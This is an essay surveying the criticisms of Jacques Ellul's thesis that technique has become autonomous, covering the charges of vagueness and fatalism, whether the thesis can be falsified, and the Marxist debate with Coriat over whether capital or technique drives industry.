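# Critics of Jacques Ellul's claim that technology has become autonomous

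## What Ellul meant by technique, and the complaint that the word is too vague

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist, historian of institutions and lay Protestant theologian. He is best known for claiming that the search for efficient methods now develops by its own logic, and that politics, economics and morals have lost the power to direct it. Critics have attacked this claim for more than sixty years. They call it vague, fatalistic and impossible to refute, and say he overlooks the choices and interests that shape technology. The charge of vagueness comes first here because we need to know what technique is before we can judge whether it is out of control.

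In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book made from Canadian radio interviews of 1979, Ellul described a poor childhood around the docks of Bordeaux and recalled earning his own living from the age of fifteen. According to Comment's magazine profile *Jacques Ellul and Technology's Trade-Off*, he took part in the Resistance during the war and taught at the University of Bordeaux from 1946 to 1980.

Ellul set out the argument in two books. *The Technological Society* came out in French in 1954 (as *La Technique*) and in English in 1964. The sociologist Frank Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, recounts that the novelist Aldous Huxley first recommended the book to the Americans who arranged the translation. *The Technological System* followed in French in 1977 and in English in 1980. The first book's translator kept the French word "technique", which the second's translated as "technology".

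### The definition

In the "Note to the Reader" that opens *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) defines technique as the "totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency". The definition applies to every field of human activity, and Ellul adds that the efficiency is relative to a given stage of development.

Ellul defines technique as a "totality of methods", so the word covers more than machinery. He grants that technique began with machines, and he calls the machine "pure technique", but he counts it as a small part of the whole. Besides mechanical technique and the intellectual technique found in card indexes and libraries, he names three large subdivisions. Economic technique runs from the organization of labour to economic planning. The technique of organization covers big firms, armies, police forces and the law. Human technique, which is applied to people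 themselves, runs from medicine to propaganda.

In Ellul's definition, the phrase "rationally arrived at" separates technique from skill. A traditional swordsmith may forge an excellent blade without the kind of calculation an anthropologist does when tabulating the efficiency of Zulu swords. Ellul calls any methodical act, even splintering a flint, a "technical operation." His real subject is the "technical phenomenon," which begins when people deliberately compare methods, keep only the most efficient, and extend the habit to fields they used to leave to custom or chance.

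Ellul's qualification makes "absolute efficiency" a weaker claim than it sounds. He means the best method that calculation can identify at the time, rather than the best of the few in use, and a later discovery can displace it. He means "every field" literally, and his examples include shaving, swimming, friendship, the Normandy landings and the cremation of deportees.

Ellul's example of a machine is the spinning jenny. The flying shuttle of 1733 created more demand for yarn than spinners could meet, James Hargreaves's jenny then produced more than weavers could use, and Cartwright built his loom to absorb the surplus. Ellul's example of an office procedure is inventory analysis. A firm that buys a tabulating machine gains nothing from it until the staff reorganize their work into entering, grouping, totalling and comparing, and that routine is as much technique as the machine. His example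 of propaganda and related techniques is the mass newspaper. Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, had admired the printing press but deplored the vulgar stories it printed. Ellul replies that the stories are a technique too, because newspapers apply psychological findings to flatter readers, give their frustrations an outlet and reconcile them to a mechanized life.

### The characteristics of modern technique

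Ellul passes quickly over rationality and artificiality, which he thinks obvious, and gives most of his second chapter to the other characteristics of technique. The automatism of technical choice is the claim that once one method proves the most efficient, people adopt it without any real decision, just as nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. Self-augmentation means that technique grows through many small improvements and new combinations of older techniques, with little need for any particular inventor. Ellul adds two "laws" of self-augmentation, that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization and that it tends to proceed geometrically. Monism is the claim that all techniques share one character and are interconnected, so that nobody can keep the good ones and discard the bad, or separate a technique from its use.

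Ellul describes the historical development of this same unity as the necessary linking of techniques. He traces a chain from textile machines to factory organization, then to banking, transport and the big city, then to town planning and mass amusement. The chain ends with a state strong enough to coordinate everything and propaganda to win over the people who must live with the result. Universalism means that technique spreads to every country and into every part of life. Ellul expected France to resemble the United States within thirty years, and China to do so in perhaps eighty.

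Autonomy comes last. This thesis holds that technique develops by its own internal logic, which politics, economics and morals can delay or deflect but not direct. Ellul wrote in *The Technological System*, in a passage that Elwell quotes, that "technology ultimately depends only on itself, it maps its own route".

Applied to the economy, Ellul's thesis is that technical progress brings about economic change and no longer waits for it. He knows that capitalists buy up patents and shelve the machines, but he treats this as obstruction and as a reason to expect capitalism to fail. He argues that if a government intervenes in a technical field for sentimental or theoretical reasons, the effect is nil or harmful. If it intervenes competently, it is applying a political technique, and two techniques have merely combined. His best-known example, atomic research, fits this argument less neatly.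 He admits that the state's action was "certainly the deciding factor" and that war steered the research towards a bomb. He then argues that without the war money the peaceful uses would have stalled as well, and that the bomb was a necessary stage on the way to the reactor. On this account technique is much less than independent, since governments can settle how fast it advances, and perhaps whether it advances at all, though not the order of its stages.

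Autonomy from morals means that only technical criteria count in technical matters. Ellul writes that the police, for example, come to care whether an action works and not whether it is legal. If technicians underwent a moral conversion, he adds, they would at best stop being good technicians. He makes an exception for physical and biological laws. When bakers first mechanized, the machines saved no time because the living dough limited the pace of work. Manufacturers eventually succeeded by changing the bread and the public's taste for it.

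### The complaint

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) describes how the meaning of the English word "technology" broadened over the twentieth century. A 1909 Webster's dictionary defined it as the science of the industrial arts. By 1961, Webster's definition covered all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods, and people were already using the word more broadly in everyday speech. Winner reports that social scientists usually respond by demanding a precise working definition, and he uses Ellul as the example of what happens to writers who do without one.

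They worry partly that a word covering machines, bureaucracies and habits of mind may name no single thing that could cause anything. In *Technology*, an essay on the word, the cultural historian Leo Marx (1997) warns that once the singular noun becomes the subject of an active verb, readers take it for an agent that decides the course of events. He uses the railroad to show how much such a noun can hide. The locomotive was a small part of a system that also needed track and signals, a corporation with a great deal of capital, engineering knowledge, a trained workforce, and laws on gauges and time zones. Someone who says that "technology" changed America has not said which of these caused the change.

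Leo Marx's subject is the English word, but the point bears harder on Ellul, who writes sentence after sentence in which technique integrates, clarifies, eliminates and refuses. It also exposes a circle. Ellul says that technique transformed the modern state. Yet he counts efficient administration, policing and taxation as techniques, so part of what he presents as an effect is, by definition, already the cause. His dilemma about state intervention has the same flaw: any intervention that succeeds becomes technique by virtue of succeeding. (Whether anything could then count against the thesis is a separate question.)

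A second difficulty is that efficiency compares a result with what is given up to get it, so the word means nothing until somebody specifies both. Ellul's comparison with 3 and 4 works only after everyone has agreed on the scale, and his own examples suggest that people do change the scale. Industrialists concentrated their plants as far as they could and then tried to disperse them, and managers traded high output per head for steadier production. Ellul insists that in both cases they were only improving "the method in itself". It seems at least as natural to say that they had come to want something different.

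Ellul also rejected the one common measure available, the economist Jean Fourastié's definition of technical progress as growth in the output obtained from a fixed quantity of material or labour. He called it arbitrary and pointed to surgery, sport and the hydrogen bomb, none of which is about productivity. He was right that the definition was too narrow for his purpose. But a surgeon, a coach and a weapons designer share no measure of success, and without one "the most efficient method in every field" refers to a different standard in each field.

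Ellul does have an answer of a kind. In a book excerpt published by Mars Hill Audio, the writer explains that, for Ellul, people hold their ends constant, or assume that everyone knows them, and put all their effort into the means. On that reading, "efficient at what?" has an answer in each case, one that people inherited and no longer examine. This answers the complaint that the word is too vague, but it weakens Ellul's claim about the automatism of technical choice, because people have only stopped asking the question and could ask it again. It also doesn't show that an agreed end leaves only one best design, which constructivist historians would later dispute.

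The remaining part of the complaint is that Ellul's use of the word shifts. In the "Note to the Reader" he says that he will stress different aspects of the definition as he goes, sometimes rationality, sometimes efficiency or procedure, while the definition itself stays the same. Later he says that he will often write "technique" where others would write "science". These shifts matter because what is true of one aspect is often not true of the others. The claim that technical progress is irreversible is plausible for the internal-combustion engine, which nobody is going to un-invent, but much less plausible for an office routine or a way of thinking, since people do drop those. Automatism likewise looks convincing in an operating theatre but strange in a friendship. A reader who accepts each claim on the strength of its best example can end up applying all of them to everything Ellul calls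 technique.

### Replies and repairs

Ellul defends his definition by saying that he did not invent the category. The definition "is not a theoretical construct", he says, because he examined one activity after another, looked at what people in general call technique, and noted the areas in which specialists say they have one. When accountants, drill sergeants and advertisers all claim to have a technique, they plausibly mean something similar, a tested procedure that does not depend on personal flair. But the fact that many people share a practice does not make that practice a single cause or an agent. Ellul partly concedes this. He calls it clumsy to speak of "Technique with a capital T", because no practitioner would recognize his own technique behind the name, but he maintains that the name stands for a reality.

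People often turn next to *Perspectives on Our Age*, because its second edition (2004) includes an appendix on common misunderstandings of technique. Willem Vanderburg, the engineer who conducted the book's interviews and had worked with Ellul for more than four years, wrote the appendix. In his prefaces to the book, he blames much of the confusion on translation. He explains that French has no exact equivalent of the English "technology", and that technology is only one branch of technique. This answers critics who thought Ellul was complaining about machines, but not those who object that the concept is too broad in any language.

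Vanderburg has two better arguments. He first argues that the concept of technique can name the principle that organizes twentieth-century society, as the concept of capital did for the nineteenth century. That is a fair account of what the concept is meant to do, but capital has owners and a unit of account, and technique has neither. He also argues that techniques form something new when they combine, just as hydrogen and oxygen form water, whose properties nobody could deduce from those of the two elements separately. That may well be true, but chemists can say what water is made of and in what proportions, and the analogy invites readers to ask Ellul to do the same for technique.

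Winner and Elwell both try to meet that demand by dividing the concept into parts. Winner calls tools, instruments, machines, weapons and gadgets "apparatus", which is what most people mean by "technology". He keeps "technique" for technical skills, methods and routines, and uses "organization" for the arrangement of people. UMSL's *Technological Determinism*, a set of university teaching notes, takes this division from the philosopher Larry Hickman's account of Winner and recommends it over Ellul's single term. Elwell's division is nearly the same. He uses "technology" for physical devices, "organization" or "bureaucracy" for social structure, and "rationalization", a term borrowed from the German sociologist Max Weber, for goal-directed procedures and ways of thinking. He keeps "technique" for all of these together. His "rationalization" is broader than Winner's "technique", which mainly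 covers what people know how to do and not how they think.

Separating devices, organizations and habits of thought lets someone state a causal claim and check it. Elwell gives the example of the computer, which was developed because the Allied armies needed accurate ballistic tables. Over the next fifty years it became standard equipment in offices, which grew larger and more centralized and adapted it to extend their own control. At each step, we can say what acted on what, and when. Elwell can then claim that devices, organizations and habits of thought reinforce one another, and historians can look for cases in which they did not, whereas Ellul makes the mutual reinforcement part of his definition of technique.

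Separating technique into parts gives up much of what made Ellul's thesis distinctive. He had already rejected a similar proposal from the historian Arnold Toynbee, who held that an age of technique was giving way to an age of organization, which might act as a remedy. Ellul answered that organization is technique applied to social and administrative life, and that separating the two encourages false hope. He called it "completely invalid" to distinguish the elements of technique in order to keep some and reject others. If the parts are separate, hope for a remedy becomes reasonable, because a strong organization might restrain a device, or a change of outlook might reform an organization.

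The division also brings purposes back into the concept of technique. Elwell defines technique as the rational methodology that people develop to attain organizational goals as efficiently as possible. This explains what technique is efficient at much better than Ellul did. But Ellul had insisted that technique pursues no end, and organizational goals belong to particular armies, firms and ministries, with particular people in charge of them. Elwell himself remarks that Ellul tends to play down the part that governments and businesses have in prompting innovation, which is hard to do once technique is defined by organizational goals.

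## Whether Ellul described a fate or a tendency, and whether he could be proved wrong

Ellul often wrote as though nobody could do anything about technique. He begins the last chapter of *The Technological Society* by looking back at the technical world he has described: "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." People inside that world find "no exit". He dismisses the Communists, who expected history to turn technical progress into freedom. He also dismisses the philosopher Henri Bergson and the Catholic thinker Emmanuel Mounier, who hoped that people would regain control of their technical means through greater spiritual strength. He writes that they all show ignorance of technique and "an impenitent idealism".

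Reviewers read Ellul as describing a fate, and Elwell collects several of their verdicts in *Technique and Control*. Rupert Hall, writing in 1965, called Ellul a "prophet of disaster" who offered no plausible way of avoiding it, and complained that he had made technique "greater than man". Howard Falk, in the same year, rejected the claim that technique had escaped human control and found the book far too pessimistic. In 2012 John Coleman called it "almost deterministic and, even, fatalistic". Coleman makes the most specific objection, arguing that every social structure depends on people who accept it, put up with it or willingly cooperate with it, and that they can withdraw their consent, as they do in revolutions.

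These reviewers mix three charges that need different answers. Pessimism is the judgement that things are going badly. Technological determinism is the causal claim that technology develops along a fixed path, that it fixes the shape of society, or both. Fatalism is the view that nothing people do will change the outcome. Someone can hold one of these views without the others. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, thinks that technology resembles an organism with its own urges, yet Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, counts him among the enthusiasts. A doctor who expects a patient to die without treatment is pessimistic but not fatalistic, since treatment would change the outcome.

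Critics most often accuse Ellul of pessimism, but this is their least damaging charge, because a gloomy theory may be true. Hall objected that Ellul cited much evidence against technique and none in its favour. *Technological Pessimism*, an essay that groups Ellul with Jürgen Habermas and Nicholas Berdyaev, likewise faults such writers for seeing only the dark side. Ellul had said in his 1954 preface that he would not draw up a balance sheet, because nobody could give a true account of everything that techniques had done. Elwell adds that the benefits were getting plenty of praise at the time. But Hall's complaint does matter to the argument about causes. If people adopt washing machines and antibiotics because they like the results, they have an ordinary reason for doing so, and an author who leaves out the benefits makes adoption look more automatic than it is.

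### Ellul's answer

Ellul replied to the charges in his January 1964 foreword to the revised American edition. The same volume contains the sentence about vanity.

Ellul begins by saying that he studies large groups and major trends, and that individual decisions are not visible at that level. He doesn't deny that people have "some inner sphere of freedom". But he believes in a collective social reality that is independent of the individual, and he admits that sociologists disagree about this. Winner traces the premise to Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist who looked for the causes of a social fact, such as a suicide rate, in earlier social facts rather than in the minds of individuals.

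Ellul makes his forecast conditional. If each person abdicates responsibility for values, leads a trivial existence and aims only to adapt more successfully, then everything will happen as he has described, and "the determinants will be transformed into inevitabilities". He writes that his forecast, an extrapolation, "never represents more than a probability, and may be proved false by events".

Ellul gives three examples of what could upset his forecast. A general war could destroy technological society along with most of its members. A growing number of people could become fully aware of the threat and decide to change the course of events. Or God could intervene. Ellul thinks sociological analysis cannot take account of any of these. He compares himself to a physician who forecasts the course of tuberculosis while knowing that the patient may recover by a miracle or die suddenly of a heart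 attack. He proposes no remedy, because he can find "no breach in the system of technical necessity", but he tells each reader to look for ways of resisting at work, in religion and in the family.

Thirteen years later, in *The Technological System*, he complained that some readers had taken him to mean that technique was absolutely autonomous. He compared it to a sovereign state, which can't do whatever it pleases because it has to live among other states, but isn't a colony or an occupied country either. Technique needs money, and political decisions and economic crises affect it. A government can even halt technical progress. But Ellul says that when politics and technique conflict, politics will inevitably lose, and that a decision against a technological imperative "would ultimately be ruinous for politics itself".

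The comparison with sovereign states implies a weaker kind of autonomy than Ellul's theory does. Sovereign states sometimes lose disputes for good, or sign treaties that bind them for generations, and they remain sovereign. Ellul accepts that technique can be delayed and obstructed, but not that politics can defeat it permanently. He has given up absolute autonomy but still holds that technique is guaranteed to win eventually, which is the claim the critics were objecting to.

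Ellul gave a different kind of answer in an interview with David Menninger, quoted in Gill's *Jacques Ellul*. He said that people do nothing if they believe things will sort themselves out, and act only when a situation looks "absolutely deadlocked and tragic". He credited Karl Marx with the tactic of describing the workers' position as hopeless in the expectation that, once they saw this, they would look for a way out. Ellul said that he too had described what would happen "as long as man does nothing". He thought people had a few ways to intervene and could use them to change the course of social evolution.

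### Whether the answer holds together

In the foreword, Ellul says that nothing one person does or thinks has any effect "here and now" on the workings of society, politics or the economy. This seems to undermine the rest of the foreword. A few pages later he asks every reader to resist, which looks pointless if their acts have no influence.

One way to reconcile the two statements is to treat resistance as a private matter. Ellul defines freedom as overcoming necessity, and says that a person who recognizes what constrains him has already begun to act freely. A person could do this without changing society. On this reading Ellul is consistent, but he has not answered the charge of fatalism, which was about the fate of society.

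The better reading emphasizes the words "here and now". When Ellul says that an increasing number of people could invalidate his forecast, he seems to have in mind something like a bank run, in which one depositor's withdrawal does nothing to the bank but thousands on the same morning can close it. This fits awkwardly with his statement that social reality does not consist of "the addition and combination of individual actions", but the two are compatible, because a collective fact can be more than a sum of individual acts and still change when enough of those acts change. On this reading Ellul is not a fatalist, but his sentence about vanity is false as he wrote it, or at best an exaggeration.

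Gill accepts that this is an exaggeration, and says Ellul habitually overstates in an attempt to provoke a response that might redeem the situation. But if so, readers can't tell which statements Ellul meant literally. Matlack finds it unclear whether Ellul is describing society as it is or following the logic of technique to an extreme, and thinks this may be the book's most serious weakness. Anyone who cites Ellul to show that people have already lost control of artificial intelligence has to read him literally, which implies that it is too late to resist. The conditional forecast in the foreword is enough to support a warning that people will lose control unless they act.

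Ellul saw hope for collective resistance in the social movements of the late 1960s, according to Elwell. But Elwell argues that such movements invariably fight the harms of technique with more technique, through regulation, planning, surveillance and propaganda, and so end up spreading it. Holford and Saives (2013), in *The future (and the now) according to Jacques Ellul*, report that Ellul himself wanted a revolution of personal acts repeated every day, because a mass movement risked falling back into technique. The way out that he offers in the foreword is therefore very narrow. People must change their conduct in large numbers, but as soon as they organize to do it they are using technique. Coleman's point about consent shows the flaw in this reasoning. People who organize a boycott use a method, but they also refuse something, and the refusal can succeed even if the method counts as technique.

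### The determinist label

Ellul's defenders mostly reject the word "determinist". His translator, John Wilkinson, argued in an introduction to *The Technological Society* that Ellul was describing inertia, the tendency of institutions to keep going as they are. On this reading, the near future will probably resemble the recent past, but things could have turned out otherwise. Inertia explains why a society keeps the techniques it has, but not why new ones should multiply at a growing rate, as Ellul claimed in his account of self-augmentation.

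Winner offers a better defence, pointing out that critics often refute things Ellul never said. Ellul does not deny that governments choose which research to fund, or that a particular technique can run into barriers, but he says such choices make no significant difference to the whole ensemble of techniques. Winner then sets out the conditions on which the ensemble's growth depends: people everywhere are willing to seek and use innovations, every technical field has an organized body of workers, and existing devices and methods can supply the parts of new ones. If all of these hold, rapid growth is assured. *In and Out of Control* similarly presents the thesis as a naturalistic account of the conditions under which technique displaces other values, in contrast to Martin Heidegger's philosophy. Such a conditional theory isn't fatalistic, because people could stop wanting innovations or stop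 funding laboratories.

Ellul's evidence that inventions are inevitable includes how often several people make the same discovery independently. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber had drawn a similar conclusion from such cases, including the telegraph, the telephone and photography. Winner adds testimony from scientists. In 1945 the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the bombing of Hiroshima with his fellow prisoners of the Allies. He argued that one of them, Otto Hahn, bore no special guilt for having discovered uranium fission, because Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have made the discovery a few years later.

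This is decent evidence that no single discoverer is indispensable, but weaker evidence that nobody could have stopped what followed, which the prisoners had an obvious motive to believe. Winner himself criticizes Ellul for blurring the difference between laboratory work and the use people make of a discovery. He also asks whether Ellul has built his conclusion into his method, since a sociologist who sets individual decisions aside at the start is bound to find that they explain nothing.

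Winner prefers the term "technological drift" for modern technological change, and he illustrates the problem with Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland. In the 1960s they took up snowmobiles to make herding faster, which had consequences nobody had chosen. They gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals tame, and the herds became less fertile, possibly because the mechanized roundups strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines and dropped out of herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal.

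Drift convincingly explains how people can make deliberate choices and still lose control of the outcome. But it supports Ellul less than it might seem to, because drifting societies move in many directions towards uncertain ends, whereas Ellul says that technique is building a single "monolithic" world. The Skolt case shows that a new machine can upset a way of life, but it gives no reason to think that the upheaval followed from an internal logic of technique.

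Holford and Saives defend Ellul by looking for the human motives behind technique. They list Samuel Florman, Lewis Mumford and Alvin Toffler among the writers who have been read as portraying him as a "hard" determinist, and answer with passages from his later books in which greed, the desire for power and the fear of freedom drive people. Holford and Saives argue that if people could master these impulses, they could control technique. That would make Ellul less of a determinist, but he would also have to give up the autonomy thesis, because a technique driven by greed and fear does not depend only on itself.

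Matlack looks to Ellul's theology, which sets freedom and hope against the necessity described in his sociology. Ellul meant the two to be read together and regretted that nobody did so. But he had not told readers this in *The Technological Society*, so critics could fairly judge the book by itself. The theology also does not answer their sociological objections. Readers who do not share Ellul's faith have only the sociology to rely on, and even believers need to know whether it is right.

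Part of this dispute is about what "technological determinism" means. In 1994, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three accounts of it. On the normative account, technology governs a society when people let efficiency and productivity replace political and moral argument. On the unintended-consequences account, technology shapes society through effects that nobody planned or can control. The nomological account is much stricter and holds that, given the state of technology and the laws of nature, society has only one possible future.

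Ellul fits the normative account best, since he thinks that technicians accept only technical criteria and that the public has come to agree with them. He also fits the unintended-consequences account, because he expects each technique to create problems that require further techniques. It is less clear whether he fits the nomological account. In the foreword he prefers to speak of "repetitions" and "interdependencies" rather than laws, but he had formulated two laws of technical growth, and in the last chapter he says that the new technical milieu "has its own specific laws".

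According to *Does Technology Drive History?*, The Frailest Thing's review of the volume containing Bimber's chapter, Bimber thinks only the nomological account should be called technological determinism. By that standard, Ellul's position in the foreword is not technological determinism. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, replies that hardly anyone has ever held the nomological view, so Bimber's definition excludes most of the theories that people wanted to discuss. Swer prefers a looser sense, in which technology determines society by shaping and limiting it. Merritt Roe Smith, who edited the volume with Leo Marx, names Ellul as one of three key determinists, and Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, list determinism among the "powerful theses" that they credit to him. Ellul's defenders have shown that he need not be a fatalist, but it is still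 fair to call him a determinist in this ordinary sense.

### Whether anything could count against him

On the milder reading, Ellul described a tendency with exceptions, which almost no single event could disprove. This invites the complaint that his thesis is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would show it to be false. Critics have seldom made this complaint in print, but Matlack reports that a sociology professor, whom he does not name, wrote that nobody could falsify the thesis because it was largely true by definition. Ellul's treatment of the state has the same circularity, as noted earlier, because he counts any successful intervention as a political technique. On the milder reading, his forecast is also hard to disprove because it has no deadline.

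Germany's exit from nuclear power shows why Ellul's theory is hard to disprove. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German parliament voted to close the country's reactors, and operators shut down the last three in April 2023. On Ellul's theory, a government can do this but will eventually suffer for defying technique. If German industry declines because electricity costs too much, a follower of Ellul can cite the decline as the predicted harm. If wind turbines, solar panels and batteries successfully replace the reactors, the follower can say that one set of techniques has displaced another and that technique still dominates. And if Germany prospers, the follower can say that the harm is still to come, because the theory predicts it only "ultimately" and gives no date.

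Ellul's remarks on energy make the case even harder to judge. In *The Technological System* he blames politicians for the great technological errors, including the choice of a particular line of atomic development and the choice of oil over coal and dams. A follower could therefore argue that the German state made a mistake when it backed nuclear power and corrected it by abandoning nuclear power. The theory doesn't let us predict which policy is required by technique.

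The reply about wind and solar power has some merit. Ellul's claim is about the ensemble of techniques, so the loss of one industry doesn't refute it, just as one bankruptcy doesn't refute the claim that an economy is growing. But economists can say what a shrinking economy would look like, and Ellul would likewise need to say what we would observe if people had succeeded in directing the ensemble.

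Ellul deserves credit for saying that events might prove him wrong. The events he named, however, are all interruptions. If a war or an act of God halted technical progress, that would disprove his forecast but not his account of technique. The awakening of a large number of people is a more useful example, but only if we can recognize it by something other than its effect on technique. Otherwise, whenever technique is held back, his followers can say that people must have woken up.

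Some of Ellul's predictions are easier to prove wrong. He gave dates by which France and China would come to resemble the United States, though he did not say how to measure the resemblance. He also discussed scientists' forecasts, taken from the weekly *L'Express*, that in the year 2000 food would be wholly synthetic, knowledge would be sent straight to the nervous system and natural reproduction would be banned. Matlack recounts Ellul's argument that only a totalitarian dictatorship could bring about such a world. The world did not come about, so nobody has tested the argument.

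A fair test of Ellul's thesis would need its terms set before the outcome was known. For Germany, someone in 2011 would have had to say whether technique favoured keeping the reactors, and by what measure, such as the cost of electricity or the reliability of supply. They would also have had to choose comparison countries, a date and the size of loss that would count as punishment, and to say whether switching to other energy sources counted for the thesis, against it or not at all. One country proves little, so the test should cover a list of bans and withdrawals chosen without regard to how they turned out. If governments regularly abandoned the technically favoured option and suffered no such loss, Ellul would be wrong that politics always loses.

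Elwell says in *Technique and Control* that the growth and centralization of industry and other institutions have further "verified" Ellul's theory, and he points to automation, surveillance, political polarization and the return of fascism. He is right that a theory of this kind should be tested against all the available evidence, and he accepts in principle that events could prove it wrong. But he chose these examples after the fact, gives no measure of how much each has grown, and does not say what would have counted against Ellul. Max Weber's theory of rationalization, which Elwell says Ellul built on, would also lead us to expect much of this growth.

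Ellul gets some credit for predicting that techniques for watching and influencing people would spread, since they might not have. Their spread supports the existence of a tendency but doesn't establish its cause. Surveillance would have grown in much the same way if governments and companies had wanted it for their own purposes.

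## Marxists on whether capital or technique is in charge

Marxists say that the owners of capital choose machines to make money and control their workers, purposes that Ellul leaves out. In their view, the process looks automatic only because competition pushes every owner towards much the same choices. Ellul knew this position well, since his own thinking had started from Karl Marx. According to an editor's note in Ellul's *Presence in the Modern World*, he considered Marx's analysis correct for the nineteenth century but held that technique had become the main driver of history in the twentieth. Marxists reject his claim in *Perspectives on Our Age* that power and the capacity to reproduce value "are no longer tied to capital; they are now inherent in technique".

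### The case for capital

Ellul thought the French economist Benjamin Coriat had made the most complete case for the Marxist view in *Science, technique et capital* (1976), and answered it at length in *The Technological System*.

Coriat starts with a firm's owners or managers, who decide whether to buy a machine, and adopts Marx's two reasons why they buy one. The first is that machinery yields more surplus labour, the part of the day in which workers produce value beyond their own wages. A worker on an eight-hour day might need four hours to produce the equivalent of the wage, which leaves four for the employer. If machinery makes food and clothing cheap enough that three hours cover the wage, the employer gets five. The second reason is that a machine can give the employer more control over how people work.

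On this account, a technically superior machine may sit unused. Marx's example in *Capital* was a stone-breaking machine, invented in America, which the English did not use because they paid stone-breakers so little that the machine would have raised their costs. A firm counts its own costs and leaves out the worker's exhaustion or boredom unless it has to pay for them. Marxists therefore see the apparent logic of efficiency as the logic of capital. This at least gives a plain answer to what technique is efficient at, which Ellul's definition left open.

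Finally, these critics argue that the idea of technique being in control conceals who is to blame for a layoff and who gains from it. The historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011), called technological determinism a "legitimating prop for capitalism, lending to domination the sanction of destiny". *Technology and Liberation*, an essay from the journal *Radical Philosophy*, makes the related charge that writers who treat technology as a thing with powers of its own hide how fragile capitalism is. These objections concern how people use the theory, which may be true even if employers find it convenient.

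According to Ellul, Coriat named the Czech philosopher Radovan Richta as his opponent; Ellul mentions no attack on himself. Richta's *Civilization at the Crossroads* (1966) was a sensation in Czechoslovakia and was translated into eleven languages, according to Public Seminar's *Automation with a Socialist Face*. Richta held that science had become a productive force inherently hostile to private property. Coriat accused him of avoiding the law of value, Marx's principle that labour time governs the rates at which goods exchange, and with it the question of who puts science to work. The accusation applies even more to Ellul, because he gives technique a larger role than Richta did.

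### The Soviet Union and the West

Ellul replied that technique had the same structure and effects in the Soviet Union as in the West, although the Soviet state had abolished private capital. Holford and Saives quote another of his books, in which he says that Soviet leaders had caught "the technical fever" and obeyed the same rules as capitalist ones. Coriat answered that the Soviet Union was not socialist, and that China showed what technique could look like in a socialist country. Ellul thought this was evasive, and said that China looked different because most of its industry had not yet reached the technological stage.

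Coriat's answer protects his theory but makes it hard to test. If no industrial country counts as socialist, nobody can compare technique under capital with technique without it. Ellul was also largely right about China, which went on to build the same kinds of factories and ports as other industrial countries. But China did so after 1978 by admitting private firms and foreign investors, so a Marxist can still attribute those methods to capital.

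Ellul's favourite illustration was Cuajone, a rich copper deposit in Peru that was very hard to mine. In 1968 Peru asked the Soviet Union for help. Soviet experts studied the site, concluded that only the United States had the technology to work it properly, and advised Peru to give the job to the Americans. Ellul took this to show that technical needs depend on technical means, not ideology, and that "only the technological weight gives true superiority".

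The story shows that the Peruvians needed equipment to mine copper, whatever their ideology. But they could still choose whether to mine at all and bargain over the terms, so it does not show that technique decided anything. The Americans who had the equipment also had the money. Ellul himself says that applying new techniques takes more and more capital, and that in capitalist countries a project must promise a profit. He still denies that money steers technique, but investors strongly influence which techniques survive by rejecting every project they expect to be unprofitable.

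The resemblance between Soviet and Western industry has a simpler explanation, which is that the Soviet state copied. Lenin recommended the American engineer Frederick Taylor's methods of factory management in 1918, and in 1929 the government signed a contract with Ford for help in building a car plant at Nizhny Novgorod. Stalin told industrial managers in 1931 that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and had ten years to catch up or go under. Doctrine made the copying easier. In classical Marxist theory, as the philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, explains, the workers destroy capitalism's political apparatus but keep its technological apparatus and socialize it. (The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who presents *Transforming Technology* as a revision of the idea of socialism, wants to change the technology as well.)

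A state that fears invasion has good reason to copy its enemy's steel mills, whatever it thinks of capitalism. Ellul could accept this and say that rivalry is merely how technique advances. But it matters whether rivalry or technique is the cause, because rivals can sometimes reach agreements. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. Ellul's critics will point out that the treaty held for thirty years, and his followers that the United States then withdrew.

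The two systems were also less alike than Ellul supposed. Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets. A new process that stopped production for a month could cost them the bonus, and a successful one brought a higher target the next year, so they often turned down better methods. Ellul had written that an economic system that challenges the technological imperative "is doomed", and the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 can be read as support for this. But until then, Soviet rules of ownership and reward affected which techniques factories adopted, as Marxists would expect.

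Coriat also has difficulty explaining Nazi Germany. Marcuse (1941) observed that the regime put the technical efficiency of its imperial project above the usual standard of profitability, so profit was not in charge there. Technique was not in charge either, because the regime had chosen conquest and judged efficiency by how well it served that goal.

### Workers, Taylor and the future of capitalism

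Ellul asked whether the working class was more dominated in the 1970s than a century earlier, as it should have been if every new machine gave employers more control over workers. He thought it obviously was not. In most respects he was right, because French workers by then had shorter hours, paid holidays and legal protection against dismissal. But they had won much of this through strikes and legislation, and people can gain rights as citizens while losing their say over their work.

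In support of his argument, he says that the rate of surplus value is falling, just as Marx predicted, but Marx predicted a fall in the rate of profit. The rate of surplus value is the surplus divided by wages, while the rate of profit is the surplus divided by wages plus machinery and materials. A firm that spends 100 on wages and 100 on machinery and materials, and makes a surplus of 100, has a rate of surplus value of 100 per cent and a rate of profit of 50 per cent. If it mechanizes, so that machinery and materials cost 400 and the surplus rises to 150, the rate of surplus value rises to 150 per cent while the rate of profit falls to 30 per cent. A falling rate of profit is therefore compatible with increasing exploitation.

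Ellul is more convincing when he says that Coriat mistook the factory of Taylor's day for the whole of technique. Taylor timed workers' movements, broke jobs into small tasks and moved the planning into an office. Ellul thought that Coriat's criticism fitted the workplace of 1930, and that modern techniques were pushing people to the edge of production or had nothing to do with producing goods. He was too quick to call Taylor obsolete, since software now times warehouse workers. But surplus labour explains little about a public hospital's surgical methods or a police force's files, and Ellul meant his theory to cover those too.

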